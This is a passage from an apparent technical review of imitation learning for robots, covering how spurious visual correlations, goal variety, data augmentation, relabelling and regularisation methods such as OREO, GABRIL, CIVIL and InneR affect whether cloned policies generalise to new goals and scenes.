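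The same thing can happen by accident. In one sub-dataset of Open X-Embodiment, people moving about changed the background, and these changes happened to coincide with changes of task. In another, the lighting changed occasionally, but independently of the task. Xing and colleagues expect only changes that coincide with the task to encourage shortcuts.

### A third object, filmed from both sides

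The last row of the rail table has a close counterpart on a real robot. Xing and colleagues put a tissue bag and a snack bag on a table and recorded 20 demonstrations of each instruction, filming the tissue bag task only with the left camera and the snack bag task only with the right one. They fine-tuned π0 on these recordings, then tested it with the cameras swapped, in ten trials per condition. π0 tended to pick the bag that the camera in use had filmed during the demonstrations. The researchers then added demonstrations of a third object filmed by both cameras.

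| Training data for π0 | Shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Plus a third object, filmed by both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| Two objects, plus generated images from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

With the new demonstrations, each camera went with two instructions, so the camera alone no longer determined what the robot should do. Object and camera were still correlated, but if the third object made up half of each camera's recordings, the normalised correlation fell from 1 to 0.4. The demonstrations still included neither the tissue bag from the right nor the snack bag from the left.

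The third object also brought more demonstrations, which could explain part of the gain. For comparison, the last row of the table involved no new demonstrations. Xing and colleagues used ZeroNVS, a model that generates new views of a scene from a single photograph, to recreate each camera's recordings from the other camera's viewpoint. This viewpoint augmentation supplies the missing combinations directly, but it helped less than the third object did. They mention visual artefacts as a weakness of current augmentation models.

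The researchers also tried augmenting the objects. The banana demonstrations came from the left camera with a yellow tablecloth, and the watermelon demonstrations from the right camera with no tablecloth. Software cut the target object out of each image, filled in the background and pasted the other object in the same place. It then put the original object back elsewhere as a distractor. The recorded action still roughly suits the edited image because the arm moves to the same spot, but a watermelon and a banana need different grips. The shortcut score fell from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real robot. A simpler version of the edit lowered it from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation, where the researchers did not measure task success.

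Augmentation can create a new pairing only if the recorded action stays valid. Software can change the tablecloth in the carrot task or paste a potato over the carrot. It can't turn a recording of an arm moving to the plate into a demonstration for the sink unless it also moves the sink to where the plate was.

### The same two goals in new pairs

An older experiment kept the same goals but paired them with different starts. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *GTI*, had people steer a robot arm through two kitchen tasks. In one, the robot took bread from the table, put it in a bowl and put the bowl in an oven. In the other, it took bread from a covered container, put it in the same bowl and put the bowl on a plate. The researchers trained a GCBC policy on camera images, with the final image of each recording as the goal, and ran 20 trials for each combination of start and goal.

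| Start and goal | Trained on human demonstrations | Trained on generated recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Table to oven | 60% | 50% |
| Container to plate | 50% | 70% |
| Table to plate | 0% | 80% |
| Container to oven | 0% | 50% |

The policy trained on human demonstrations never succeeded on a new pairing of start and goal, although it had seen both starts and both goals. Both tasks pass through a point where the bread is in the bowl and the robot is holding it, and the researchers used this overlap to produce the second dataset. They trained another policy that picks a possible future image at random and tries to reach it. From the shared point, it could continue towards either the oven or the plate. They ran it until they had 50 successful recordings from each start, then trained the same kind of GCBC policy on those recordings.

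Both datasets contained two starts and two goals, so the number of goals can't explain the difference. The second dataset came from a robot instead of people, but that is unlikely to explain both a rise from 0% to 80% on one pair and a fall from 60% to 50% on another.

A GCBC policy can fail on new goals even without pixel input. Mandlekar and colleagues simulated a task in which a point moves across a square through a narrow gap in the middle, and the policy receives only coordinates. All 1,000 demonstrations went from one top corner to the opposite bottom corner. The GCBC policy always reached its goal on these routes, but never did when the goal was on the same side as the start.

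### Goals outside the training range

Adding training goals within one region doesn't guarantee success outside it. *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) begins with an example in which a point moves in a plane. The expert heads straight for the goal, moving at most one unit per step in each dimension, and the training goals lay mostly on the upper half of a circle. A policy cloned from clean demonstrations also reached goals on the lower half and on a circle twice as large, but one cloned from noisy demonstrations fitted the noise and failed.

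Their main benchmark was harder, with 26 simulated tasks for a robot arm or hand and demonstrations from agents trained by reinforcement learning. In 9 tasks the starts and goals were within the training range, and in the other 17 the starts, the goals or both were outside it. Plain cloning succeeded 59.5% of the time on the first group and 21.7% on the second. For lifting, the success rate was 72.4% on low goals like those in training and 3.0% on high ones.

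The pushing tasks separate a new goal from a new start. The training data covered only the right side of the table.

| Where the box starts | Where the box should go | Success of plain cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 78.9% |
| Right | Left | 25.6% |
| Left | Right | 33.5% |
| Left | Left | 20.9% |

A familiar goal helped little if the box started in an unfamiliar place, so the 17-task average overstates how much of the failure is due to goals alone. The policies received positions instead of images, so irrelevant pixels could not have affected the results. The results are from 2023 and used small networks, and the best method at the time already reached 70.9% on the 17 tasks. It combined imitation with relabelling and gave more weight to actions with a higher learned estimate of future reward.

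In *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize*, Song (2025) studied new start–goal pairs and new scenes separately, this time with images. Two agents navigated simulated buildings using a forward-facing camera and the distance and direction to the goal. One learned by cloning shortest paths, and the other learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Both trained on 2,000 start–goal pairs in each of four buildings.

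The clone succeeded about 96% of the time on training pairs. It did worse on new pairs in the same buildings, where the PPO agent reached 96.75%, and it also trailed PPO in new buildings. Training on another 2,000 pairs per building improved the clone in both settings. It then nearly matched PPO on a measure that rewards short routes, but its success rate was still much lower.

Song argues that PPO does better because it also learns from detours and failures and can reuse parts of them on new routes, whereas the clone has seen only shortest paths. When the clone reaches the goal, it does so by the shortest path, which fits this explanation but also fits covariate shift, because shortest paths contain no examples of getting back on course. Song predicts that PPO would keep its lead even over a clone trained on unlimited demonstrations, but the experiment compared only two amounts of data.

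Training in four buildings instead of one helped both agents in new buildings but made them worse on new start-goal pairs in the buildings they had trained in, and the clone's performance dropped more. Song suspects the drop occurred because similar starts and goals require different routes in different layouts. Adding buildings did not make up for having too few goals in each.

### Which kinds of variety help

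Recording time is limited, so it matters which factors a laboratory varies. Saxena, Bronars and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Learning from Large-Scale Datasets for Robot Manipulation*, used simulation to change one factor at a time. A robot had to open a drawer and put a bowl inside. It learned from a few demonstrations of this task and a larger supporting dataset that differed from the task in one respect. In the last column of the table, the supporting dataset also varied widely in that respect.

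| What differed from the target task | Task demonstrations only | With a uniform supporting dataset | With a varied supporting dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 17% | 43% | 90% |
| Object texture | 30% | 93% | 90% |
| Table texture | 43% | 67% | 83% |
| Object layout | 10% | 27% | 57% |

Varying the camera position made the largest difference, while object texture hardly mattered. Camera variety raised success from 67% to 80% when the table texture differed, perhaps because moving the camera also changes the background. The finding about textures is limited because the lighting and object shapes stayed the same. An object's colour would also matter more if the instruction referred to it.

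*Multi-Camera View Scaling for Data-Efficient Robot Imitation Learning* (2026) proposes training on images of the same scenes from several camera positions, which is an easy way to vary the viewpoint without creating new correlations. If every camera films every demonstration, the viewpoint can't predict the task, whereas it predicted the task perfectly when Xing and colleagues gave each task its own viewpoint.

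Saxena and colleagues also tested whether adding data from DROID, a large dataset that several laboratories recorded, helped on six real tasks. Policies trained on 20 to 50 task demonstrations succeeded in 5% to 60% of trials. When they added all of DROID, success fell to zero on every task. When they added only recordings with the relevant object or skill and a similar camera position, success was between 35% and 85%. They suggest that the full dataset taught the policy motions that the target task didn't need.

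A laboratory that wants a policy for only one task can therefore get a better one by narrowing its data. This is consistent with the case for more goals, because each of these policies had to do only one task. A policy that must respond to new requests needs demonstrations of the other goals, which narrowing the data would remove.

### Removing misleading demonstrations

Selection can also weaken a spurious correlation that is already in the data. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, start by running a trained policy and noting which runs succeed. For each action the policy took, they estimate how much each demonstration contributed to it. The score of a demonstration d is the average, over test runs, of

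R · (1/T) · Σ e(d, a)

where R is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, T is the number of steps, and the sum goes over the actions a in the run. The term e(d, a) estimates how much the log-probability of a would rise if d counted slightly more in training. The estimate uses gradients, so there is no need to retrain the policy without each demonstration in turn. A demonstration that encouraged the actions in failed runs gets a low score, and the researchers remove the lowest-scoring ones.

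They tested this on the robot that pulled books off a shelf, where horizontal pulling mostly occurred against a white background. Against white, the policy succeeded in 44% of trials before the selection and 84% afterwards, with 25 trials each. Before the selection, it often pulled a book horizontally when another was on top, and the top book fell.

Two other selection methods misidentified the cause of failure. One trained classifiers to tell failed runs from successful ones and identified the book on top as the cause, because that book was present when the policy failed. The other selected for consistent demonstrations, so it kept the horizontal pulls, which varied less.

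Removing demonstrations worked because the dataset contained exceptions to the correlation. If every horizontal pull had been against white and every vertical pull against another colour, any subset without the correlation would have lacked one of the motions. Similarly, removing demonstrations can't help a single-goal policy respond to new goals, because every subset of its dataset has the same single goal.

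### Relabelling as a repair

Hindsight relabelling can add goals without new demonstrations by treating states reached in the existing recordings as goals. Careful demonstrations of the carrot task add only states on the way to the plate, while less direct ones add more. If people play with the objects instead of performing one task, the recordings may even include the carrot ending up in the sink, which relabelling can use as a demonstration of that goal.

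Relabelling can't add goals that the recordings never reach. It also never pairs a state with a goal from another recording, a limitation that Lawson and colleagues set out to address.

Relabelling also has a problem when goals are images, because the goal image comes from the same recording as the current image and nearly always shows the same tablecloth under the same lamp. The policy never has to match a plate in one kitchen to a plate in another, and relabelling more frames only adds more examples of matching within the same kitchen.

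Relabelling helped modestly in the benchmark of Yang and colleagues. It raised the cloned policy's success rate from 21.7% to 28.8% on tasks outside the training range, and from 59.5% to 62.3% on tasks within it. Weighting the relabelled actions by their estimated value further raised success outside the range to 53.1%, so imitating poor actions had caused much of the remaining failure.

Yang and colleagues justify relabelling with a bound on how far a policy falls short of the expert. One term in the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. A recording of 50 frames gives 49 examples with one goal and 1,225 after relabelling. This would make the term five times smaller if the examples were independent, but all 1,225 reuse the same 49 actions. Another term measures how much the state-goal pairs in training differ from those in the test, and relabelling reduces it only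 if the added goals resemble the ones users will request.

Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, address a different weakness. Standard benchmarks often use a complete later state as the goal. If the task is to move a cube, the goal then includes the position of the arm and the speed of every joint, none of which the user cares about. Their method adds a query q, a row of zeros and ones that marks which variables count. A state s′ satisfies the goal g under the query q if

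q ⊙ s′ = q ⊙ g

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, as before. In practice, a close match is enough. During training, the method draws queries at random and hides the unmarked variables from the goal input, and the policy also receives the query itself. At test time, a user can ask for a cube position, a gripper position or both.

Letting a query specify only part of the goal state adds no new outcomes to the data, but it changes which goals count as new. Suppose the training data include the carrot on the plate with the arm on the right, but never with the arm on the left. If the query specifies the complete state, the arrangement with the arm on the left is an unseen goal. If the query specifies only the carrot's position, both arrangements are the same goal, and the policy has already trained on it.

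For GCBC, the change raised success from 21% to 65% on one single-cube dataset and from 24% to 89% on a noisier one. In two mazes, the state contains only a position, so there was nothing irrelevant to remove, and success stayed at about 20%. With two cubes, success rose from 1% to 17% on one dataset and to 10% on the other, so irrelevant variables were not the only obstacle.

Most of the gain seems to come from dropping the irrelevant variables rather than from the flexible query. Policies trained with goals that always specified only the cube's position did about as well on the single-cube datasets, at 74% and 87%. The flexible query lets users choose the type of goal after training.

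In all these experiments, the policies received lists of state variables. An image has no "carrot position" entry for a query to mark, and the pixels that show the carrot change as it moves. Vélez García and colleagues suggest replacing the variables with keypoints or with learned features for each object, but have not tested either. Until such a replacement works, a goal image will still specify the lamp and the tablecloth as well as the carrot.

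### How to spend the next recordings

Suppose a laboratory wants a robot to learn ten goals and can record demonstrations in up to ten kitchens. Before the robot moves, a camera frame shows which kitchen it is in, but not which goal it has been given. The table compares four ways of pairing goals with kitchens, assuming each recorded combination appears equally often.

| Design | Combinations to record | What the kitchen reveals about the goal | What only the goal input can supply |
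|---|---|---|---|
| Ten goals in one kitchen | 10 | 0 bits | 3.3 bits |
| Ten goals in ten kitchens, one in each | 10 | 3.3 bits | 0 bits |
| Two goals in each kitchen, each goal in two kitchens | 20 | 2.3 bits | 1 bit |
| Every goal in every kitchen | 100 | 0 bits | 3.3 bits |

The first two designs have the same number of goals and recordings, but only the first encourages the policy to use the goal. However, its background never changes, so the policy may fail in a new kitchen. The last design avoids both problems but needs ten times as many recordings.

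The third design is a compromise. The result for the third object in Xing and colleagues' experiment suggests that partial overlap can be enough. CoinRun agents also improved after their training included a few levels with a randomly placed coin, although they learned from rewards rather than demonstrations. Neither result shows how much overlap a cloned policy needs with ten goals instead of three.

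Adding a goal therefore matters most when the demonstrations cover only one. With a single goal in a scene, the goal input gives no information about the right action. Adding a second goal raises this to as much as one bit at the moment when the right action depends on the goal. Further goals in that scene matter mainly because they widen the range covered, since the lifting tasks show that a policy learns little about high goals from low ones. None of these experiments tested image-based GCBC by varying only the number of goals, starting from one, so they don't show how many are enough.

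If each goal in a dataset appears only in its own scene, adding another goal in a new scene does not force the policy to use its goal input. The laboratory would do better to record demonstrations of its existing goals in one another's scenes. If the carrot task was recorded in one kitchen and the drawer task in another, the most useful next recordings are of each task in the other kitchen.

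## Methods that reduce reliance on irrelevant pixels

A laboratory that can't record more demonstrations can still change how it trains the policy. Demonstrations alone don't show which parts of an image are irrelevant, so methods that reduce reliance on them need extra information or assumptions. Some use the demonstrator's gaze or spoken explanations. Others use the next camera image, control over the starting state, or the assumption that a policy should respond to the same change in the same way in similar situations.

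### Hiding whole objects at random

*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* reports that a cloned Pong policy played poorly because it had learned to predict the expert's moves partly from the score. The proposed remedy, OREO, hides randomly chosen objects during training so that the policy can't depend on any single one.

To recognise objects without labels, OREO trains a network to compress and reconstruct the expert's screens before any cloning begins. The network divides each screen into a grid of cells, describes each cell with a list of numbers, and replaces that list with the closest of 512 standard lists, known as codes. Cells that show similar things, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to receive the same code, so a code works as a rough label for a type of object.

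During cloning, OREO picks each code with probability one half and blanks out every cell that has it. If f(o) is the encoder's output for the screen o, and M is a grid with zeros in the blanked cells and ones elsewhere, the loss is

L_OREO = −log π(a | f(o) ⊙ M)

Training also doubles the values in the remaining cells, so the average signal stays the same when the policy later acts on complete screens. Ordinary dropout, an older technique, blanks out individual values, so neighbouring values can still reveal the score. DropBlock blanks out patches at random positions, regardless of what they show.

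The experiments used recordings of a reinforcement learning agent playing 27 Atari games, with the agent's previous action printed on each screen as a shortcut that the cloned policy could easily learn. In the table, 0% is the score of random play and 100% is the score of a human player.

| Training method | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 73.2% | 44.1% |
| Dropout | 79.0% | 47.4% |
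| DropBlock | 91.7% | 49.8% |
| OREO | 105.6% | 51.2% |

OREO did best in 15 of the 27 games. The median rose much less than the mean, which suggests that much of the improvement came from large gains in a minority of games. In the driving game Enduro, the score more than doubled, and the encoder responded to the approaching cars that the plain clone had missed. In Asterix, the score fell from 292 to 181. DropBlock, which does not identify objects, achieved more than half of OREO's average gain, so part of the benefit comes from hiding large areas of any kind.

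OREO also helped in CARLA, a driving simulator, where the policies trained on 150 demonstrations. Success on routes with one turn rose from 43% to 70%, and on longer routes from 17% to 36%.

Hiding objects spreads the policy's reliance over more of them, but it can't separate a cause from something that merely accompanies it. Take the cup and the bowl that always stands beside it, and measure both positions from their averages. If training hides each object half the time, by setting its position to zero and doubling whatever remains, the average loss of a linear policy is proportional to

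(w_c + w_d − 1)² + w_c² + w_d²

This is smallest when both weights are one third. If someone slides the bowl 20 centimetres without moving the cup, the hand shifts by 6.7 centimetres, compared with 10 after ordinary training. But when the cup and bowl move together, the hand covers only two thirds of the distance. A neural network that can detect which object is missing may avoid this undershoot, but the training still doesn't favour relying on the cup over the bowl.

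### Following the demonstrator's eyes

People playing a game or driving a car mostly look at what matters, so their gaze can supply the information that OREO lacks. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) records their gaze with an eye tracker mounted under the screen.

For each frame, the tracker gives the point where the person was looking. The method makes a gaze map by placing a blurred spot at that point and fainter, wider spots at the gaze points just before and after. These spots add up to a strong one where the person looks steadily, so quick eye movements barely show on the map.

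The network has a comparable map of its own. To compute it, the method takes the absolute values in the encoder's last convolutional layer, averages them over the feature channels, rescales them so that they sum to one, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Training then penalises the difference between the two maps:

L = L_BC + λ · (1/NM) Σᵢ ‖G(oᵢ) − gᵢ‖²

G(o) is the network's map, g is the gaze map, N is the number of frames, M is the number of pixels in each map, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The trained policy does not need an eye tracker.

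Banayeeanzade and colleagues justify the penalty with a theorem that irrelevant factors can't affect the policy if they never affect the expert's gaze and the encoder's features can be computed from the gaze map alone. Real policies don't meet the second condition, because to choose an action they need features that also describe what the expert was looking at. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to them.

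People played 15 Atari games for a total of 1,160 minutes. The researchers trained policies on the ordinary screens and on screens with the previous action printed on them. The table gives the average gain in score over plain cloning.

| Training method | Ordinary screens | Previous action printed |
|---|---|---|
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| OREO and GABRIL together | 21.9% | 29.3% |

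Gaze helped most when the screen contained a planted distractor, the printed action. But the researchers seem to have used the same recordings with and without it, so they probably added it after people had finished playing. If so, no player could have looked at it, and the assumption that players don't look at distractors was bound to hold. In a kitchen, a demonstrator may well glance at the sponge, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that distractors can attract an expert's eyes.

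In CARLA, with 200 demonstrations of ten driving tasks, the gaze-based method improved on plain cloning by 8.2% on familiar routes and by 8.5% on unseen routes with new combinations of weather and lighting. If the method mainly protected the policy against changes in appearance, the gain should have been clearly larger on the unseen routes. The similar gains suggest that gaze improved the policy's driving somewhat in general.

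Gaze data are expensive to collect, but not every demonstration needs them. In two of the games, policies still did reasonably well with only a fifth of the gaze data. The method doesn't address policies that copy their own last action, since gaze shows where to look but not which moment matters.

### Markers and spoken explanations

A demonstrator can also show directly which objects matter. In CIVIL, Dai and colleagues' method, a person sticks small printed markers on these objects and describes the task aloud while demonstrating it. For the coffee task, the person might put a marker on the cup and mention the coffee machine. The camera tracks the position of each marker, and a segmentation model finds the objects that the person marked or named. Software then blacks out the rest of the image.

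Training has two phases. A teacher encoder starts by learning from the blacked-out images. Some of its features must reproduce the marker positions, while the others can represent anything that helps to predict the expert's actions, such as whether a light is on. The policy learns from these features at the same time. In the next phase, the teacher stays fixed and a new encoder learns to produce the same features from complete images, in which software has painted over the markers:

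L_causal = Σ ‖f(y′) − c(y)‖²

Here f is the teacher, y′ is the blacked-out image, c is the new encoder and y is the complete image. The robot uses only the new encoder when it acts, so it needs neither markers nor instructions.

In one simulated test, a robot learned to pick up a red block from demonstrations in which the block always lay on the left or right of the table. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always picked up the block when it was in the middle, whereas five other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. The gap was smaller on the familiar sides, where CIVIL succeeded more than 80% of the time and the others more than 50%.

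Extra data may explain part of this advantage. The plain clone learned only from the demonstrations, while CIVIL's new encoder also trained on images of randomly placed blocks, labelled with the block's position but not with any action. The encoder had therefore learned to locate a block in the middle, and the policy only had to extend a familiar movement to that position. The result is still useful because moving a block and photographing it is much quicker than demonstrating the task again.

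Dai and colleagues also compared CIVIL with plain cloning when both had the same amount of human teaching time. Ten people taught a robot arm to put a cup under a coffee machine, with five minutes for each method. They gave about 11 demonstrations without markers and speech, and about 9 with them. The researchers then trained each method on seven minutes of the pooled data and tested it in nine layouts, three of which had the coffee machine in a new position. Over three training runs, CIVIL succeeded more than 77% of the time and plain cloning about 40%.

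The method depends on the person naming the right things. Dai and colleagues note that the person might forget an essential object or mention an irrelevant one, and the encoder learns either mistake.

As Dai and colleagues describe GROOT, an earlier method, a person scribbles on the robot's images to mark the relevant objects, and a depth camera provides a cloud of 3D points for each one. The policy works from these points, which show each object's shape and position but not the colours of the background, such as a tablecloth.

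Dai and colleagues tested a variant that used cut-out colour images instead of 3D points, and it succeeded less than 15% of the time on their real-world tasks. The variant also received features of the whole image, including distractors, so this was not a fair test of GROOT. However, the segmentation model often lost track of an object once the gripper touched it, which is when the policy most needs the object's position. This is a weakness of methods that must find the objects while the robot is acting.

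### Finding causes from the starting state

In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) aim to find and mask misleading features that don't cause the expert's actions. De Haan and colleagues have the same aim, but this method doesn't need trial runs or further input from the expert.

These methods use the fact that some features become misleading only after the expert has started to act. While someone is driving, the brake light is correlated with the traffic, the speed and the next action, because earlier events affect all of them. Before the first action there is no such history, so if the researchers choose the starting state at random, a display of the previous action is unrelated to that state.

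The procedure has four steps:

1. A network compresses each image into a few numbers, called factors, which should each describe a separate aspect of the scene.
2. The expert gives demonstrations from randomly chosen starting states.
3. For each factor, a statistical test looks for a state variable that is related both to the factor in the first image and to one of the expert's next few actions. If there is no such variable, the method masks the factor.
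4. A policy learns to copy the expert from the factors that remain.

The method keeps a factor only if some state variable S at the start is statistically dependent on the factor's first value O, and some action A within the next H steps is statistically dependent on that same S. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and with unlimited demonstrations, this never masks a factor that influences the expert. It may also keep factors that don't influence the expert.

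The method was tested on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and moving a two-jointed arm to a target. A coloured mark in the corner of each image showed the previous action. On both tasks, the masked policy did much better than plain cloning. On the pole task, it did almost as well as a policy trained with the mark covered by hand. On the arm task, it still did worse than that policy, probably because the compressed factors mixed the mark with other parts of the scene.

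The method is less useful against a sponge that always lies beside the plate. If the person who randomises the plate's position moves the sponge with it, the sponge's position depends on the plate's position, which affects the expert's actions, so the test keeps the sponge. The sponge would be masked only if the person placed the two objects independently, but then the demonstrations would no longer contain the correlation.

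### Giving the encoder a different task

Masks and penalties correct an encoder that would otherwise keep whatever predicts the expert's actions. Another option is to train the encoder on a different task, such as reconstructing the whole image, and then use it for cloning. Reconstruction may preserve the wrong details, however. In the OREO experiments on eight Atari games, cloning from a fixed encoder trained this way had an average score of 41.3%, compared with 70.8% for plain cloning, because the reconstructions lacked the fine detail needed to choose an action.

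Brandfonbrener, Nachum and Bruna (2023), in *Inverse Dynamics Pretraining Learns Good Representations for Multitask Imitation*, recommend inverse dynamics, which means predicting an action from the images before and after it. If φ is the encoder, o′ the next image and h a small network, the cloning loss and the inverse dynamics loss are

L_BC = E[(a − h(φ(o)))²]

L_ID = E[(a − h(φ(o), φ(o′)))²]

To infer the action taken between two images, the encoder has to represent what the action changed, such as the gripper's position. A tablecloth that looks the same in both images doesn't help with this.

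The researchers compared these losses on six simulated datasets. In four of them, the robot moved a point to a goal, picked up and placed an object, operated a door, or worked in a kitchen. The other two came from versions of the Meta-World benchmark, where the robot handled a range of objects. The researchers first trained each encoder on many tasks, using 450 to 10,000 demonstrations in total without task labels. They then froze the encoder and trained a small new policy on top of it with 2 to 10 demonstrations of a single task.

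Averaged over the datasets, inverse dynamics was the only pretraining method that consistently beat a policy trained from scratch on the same few demonstrations. Its advantage was largest with the fewest demonstrations. When pretraining included the test task, inverse dynamics did as well as a policy given the simulator's exact state, and encoders pretrained by behaviour cloning also beat training from scratch.

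The benefit was less certain for tasks that pretraining had not included, such as locking a door when the encoder had trained on opening, closing and unlocking it. On the door and Meta-World datasets, many of the methods did about equally well on these new tasks, and none was much better than training from scratch.

### When goals vary without labels

Inverse dynamics had a large advantage over cloning when the starting image didn't reveal the task, as in the point, pick-and-place and kitchen datasets. The difference largely disappeared on the other datasets, where the image did reveal the task.

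Brandfonbrener and colleagues explain this with a proof that cloning can produce a useless encoder. Suppose the state is a point on a circle and each task is a rotation by some angle. The expert's action is the state rotated by the task's angle:

a = c · φ(o)

where φ(o) is the state in the image o, and c is the rotation. All rotations are equally common, and the data don't include c. For any given state, the action is then equally likely to point in any direction, so

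P(a | o) = constant

The image provides no information about the action, so an encoder that maps every image to zero has the lowest possible cloning loss, even with unlimited data and a network of any size. A policy trained on that encoder can't distinguish between states, so it can't perform any of the tasks. The same proof works in higher dimensions, with a sphere in place of the circle.

Inverse dynamics avoids the problem because the next image reveals the effect of the action, whichever task the expert had in mind. If the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action,

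φ(o′) = A φ(o) + B a

then the action can be calculated from the two states, and the task c does not appear in the formula.

The proof would also fail if the cloned policy received the label c as its goal, because the policy would then need both the goal and the state to predict the action, and its encoder could no longer discard the state. Adding goals to a dataset can therefore harm the encoder if the policy isn't told which goal each demonstration is for.

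The inverse dynamics loss does not require the encoder to keep the position of a plate that never moves, though a policy needs that position to put the carrot down. If the hand is at 10 centimetres in one image and at 12 in the next, it moved 2 centimetres to the right, wherever the plate is. In the experiments, features from inverse dynamics and from cloning predicted the simulator's state better than those from the other pretraining methods, so these encoders may keep more than the loss requires, but they are not guaranteed to keep the plate's position.

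### Consistent responses to the same change

Irrelevant inputs can mislead even a policy that receives no images. *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (Christie, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studies policies whose input is a list of numbers, such as the positions of the gripper and nearby objects. Its method, InneR, is based on the idea that if moving a banana doesn't affect the right action in one situation, moving it shouldn't affect the right action in a similar one.

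The method measures how strongly each input affects each part of the action at a given state. These sensitivities form a matrix J, the policy's Jacobian. InneR averages JᵀJ over a group of states and calculates the eigenvalues of the average, λ₁ to λₙ, in descending order, where n is the number of inputs. If the action has m components and the policy ignores the same combinations of inputs throughout the group, at most m of the eigenvalues are above zero. The penalty is the share of the total that the other eigenvalues make up:

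L_InneR = (λₘ₊₁ + … + λₙ) / (λ₁ + … + λₙ)

Training adds this penalty, averaged over all the groups, to the usual imitation loss.

Suppose a policy moves a hand in one dimension, given the positions of a cup and a banana. At one state, moving the cup by 1 centimetre changes the action by 1, and moving the banana the same distance changes it by 0.3. At a similar state, the changes are 1 and −0.3. The eigenvalues of the average are 1 and 0.09, so the penalty is 0.09/1.09, or about 8%. The penalty would be zero if the policy ignored the banana at both states. It would also be zero if the banana's effect were 0.3 at both, because the response would then be consistent.

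InneR therefore discourages erratic responses to irrelevant inputs, but not consistent reliance on a shortcut. The imitation loss penalises a shortcut that fits the demonstrations imperfectly, but if the bowl always stands exactly 10 centimetres from the cup, neither part of the loss favours relying on the cup rather than the bowl.

The relevant inputs can change during a task. A robot that stacks one block on another can ignore the lower block until it has picked up the upper one. InneR therefore groups each state with the seven others in the training batch for which the policy relies on the most similar combinations of inputs, rather than requiring consistency over the whole task.

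Christie and colleagues tested the method on inputs that were spuriously correlated with the goal. A simulated robot in a four-dimensional space received 16 numbers: its own position, two possible goals, a switch indicating the correct goal, and three irrelevant entries. The irrelevant entries correlated at 0.9 with the coordinates of the correct goal in training but were random in the test. They ran a similar test with a simulated drone, where the irrelevant entries were the coordinates of a false landing target.

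| Test without the correlation | Plain cloning | InneR |
|---|---|---|
| Four-dimensional robot, simple network: distance from the goal | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| Four-dimensional robot, diffusion policy: distance from the goal | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Drone, simple network: successful landings | 77.0% | 88.4% |
| Drone, diffusion policy: successful landings | 59.4% | 76.6% |

Two older methods did worse than plain cloning in all four tests. They make the policy less sensitive to every input, including the goal, which a goal-conditioned policy has to respond to.

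On a real robot arm, the researchers trained diffusion policies to close a coffee machine, stack two cubes and push a pot. A camera system tracked the objects, and the policies received only their positions and orientations. When the input covered only the relevant objects, plain cloning succeeded in 73.3% of trials and InneR in 75.0%. When the input also included an apple, an orange and a banana, plain cloning fell to 18.3% and InneR to 56.7%. Each figure is based on 60 trials. Irrelevant inputs can therefore harm a cloned policy even when it receives no pixels.

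InneR's policies still responded to the fruit, but 15% to 19% less than the plain clones did. That reduction is modest compared with the threefold rise in success, so some of the improvement may have come from steadier responses to the relevant objects.

The method also makes training at least five times slower, and Christie and colleagues have not tried it on images. It calculates the eigenvalues of a matrix with one row for each input value, which would mean 49,152 rows for a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels.

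### New appearances and new goals

Most of these studies tested whether a policy could still do the same task when irrelevant features changed or stopped being informative. The table shows how much each study also changed the goal.

| Method | Extra information or assumption | Was the goal new in the test? |
|---|---|---|
| OREO | Similar-looking cells belong to the same kind of object | No in Atari, where the games were the same |
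| GABRIL | Where the expert looked | No in Atari; the driving test also used new routes |
| CIVIL | Which objects the person marked or named | The target was sometimes in a new place, but the task was the same |
| Masking from the starting state | Control over how each demonstration starts | The arm's target could be in a new position, but targets also varied in training |
| Inverse dynamics | The image after each action | Yes, in some datasets, but with demonstrations of the new goal |
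| InneR | Similar states call for similar responses | New positions within the range covered in training |

Whether CIVIL tested an unseen goal depends on how the goal is defined. If the goal were the coffee machine's coordinates, moving the machine would create an unseen goal. But CIVIL's policy did not receive those coordinates as a goal input. It found the machine in the image and carried out the same task as in training. The test therefore shows that the policy can locate a familiar target in a new place, but not that it can follow a request for a different target.

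None of these studies trained a policy on one goal and then asked it for another without new demonstrations.

### Why a clean encoder isn't enough

Even if one of these methods worked perfectly, so that the encoder's output contained only the task-relevant factors, a policy trained on a single goal could still fit the demonstrations without its goal input. Removing irrelevant information leaves fewer features that the policy could use instead of the goal, but using the goal still wouldn't lower the training loss.

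The methods don't provide that reason either. InneR doesn't penalise a policy for ignoring its goal input, because the policy does so consistently in every state. Pfrommer and colleagues' test would even mask a goal that was the same in every demonstration, as if it were a spurious input. They point out that a starting state that never varies is statistically independent of everything, so the test can't identify it as a cause. The same logic applies to a constant goal. Their guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it requires starting states that vary.

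An encoder that keeps only the features relevant to the training goal could make it harder to add a goal later, because the new goal may depend on features the encoder discarded. Plain cloning on plate demonstrations already allows the encoder to discard the sink's position, and some of these methods would encourage this. The demonstrator has no reason to look at the sink or mention it in these demonstrations, so GABRIL would discourage the encoder from responding to it, and CIVIL would black it out.

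OREO might do less damage here, because its encoder can initially reconstruct the whole image and the policy has to use many different objects. But cloning keeps changing the encoder, and the researchers did not test whether it retained information about objects that the task never required.

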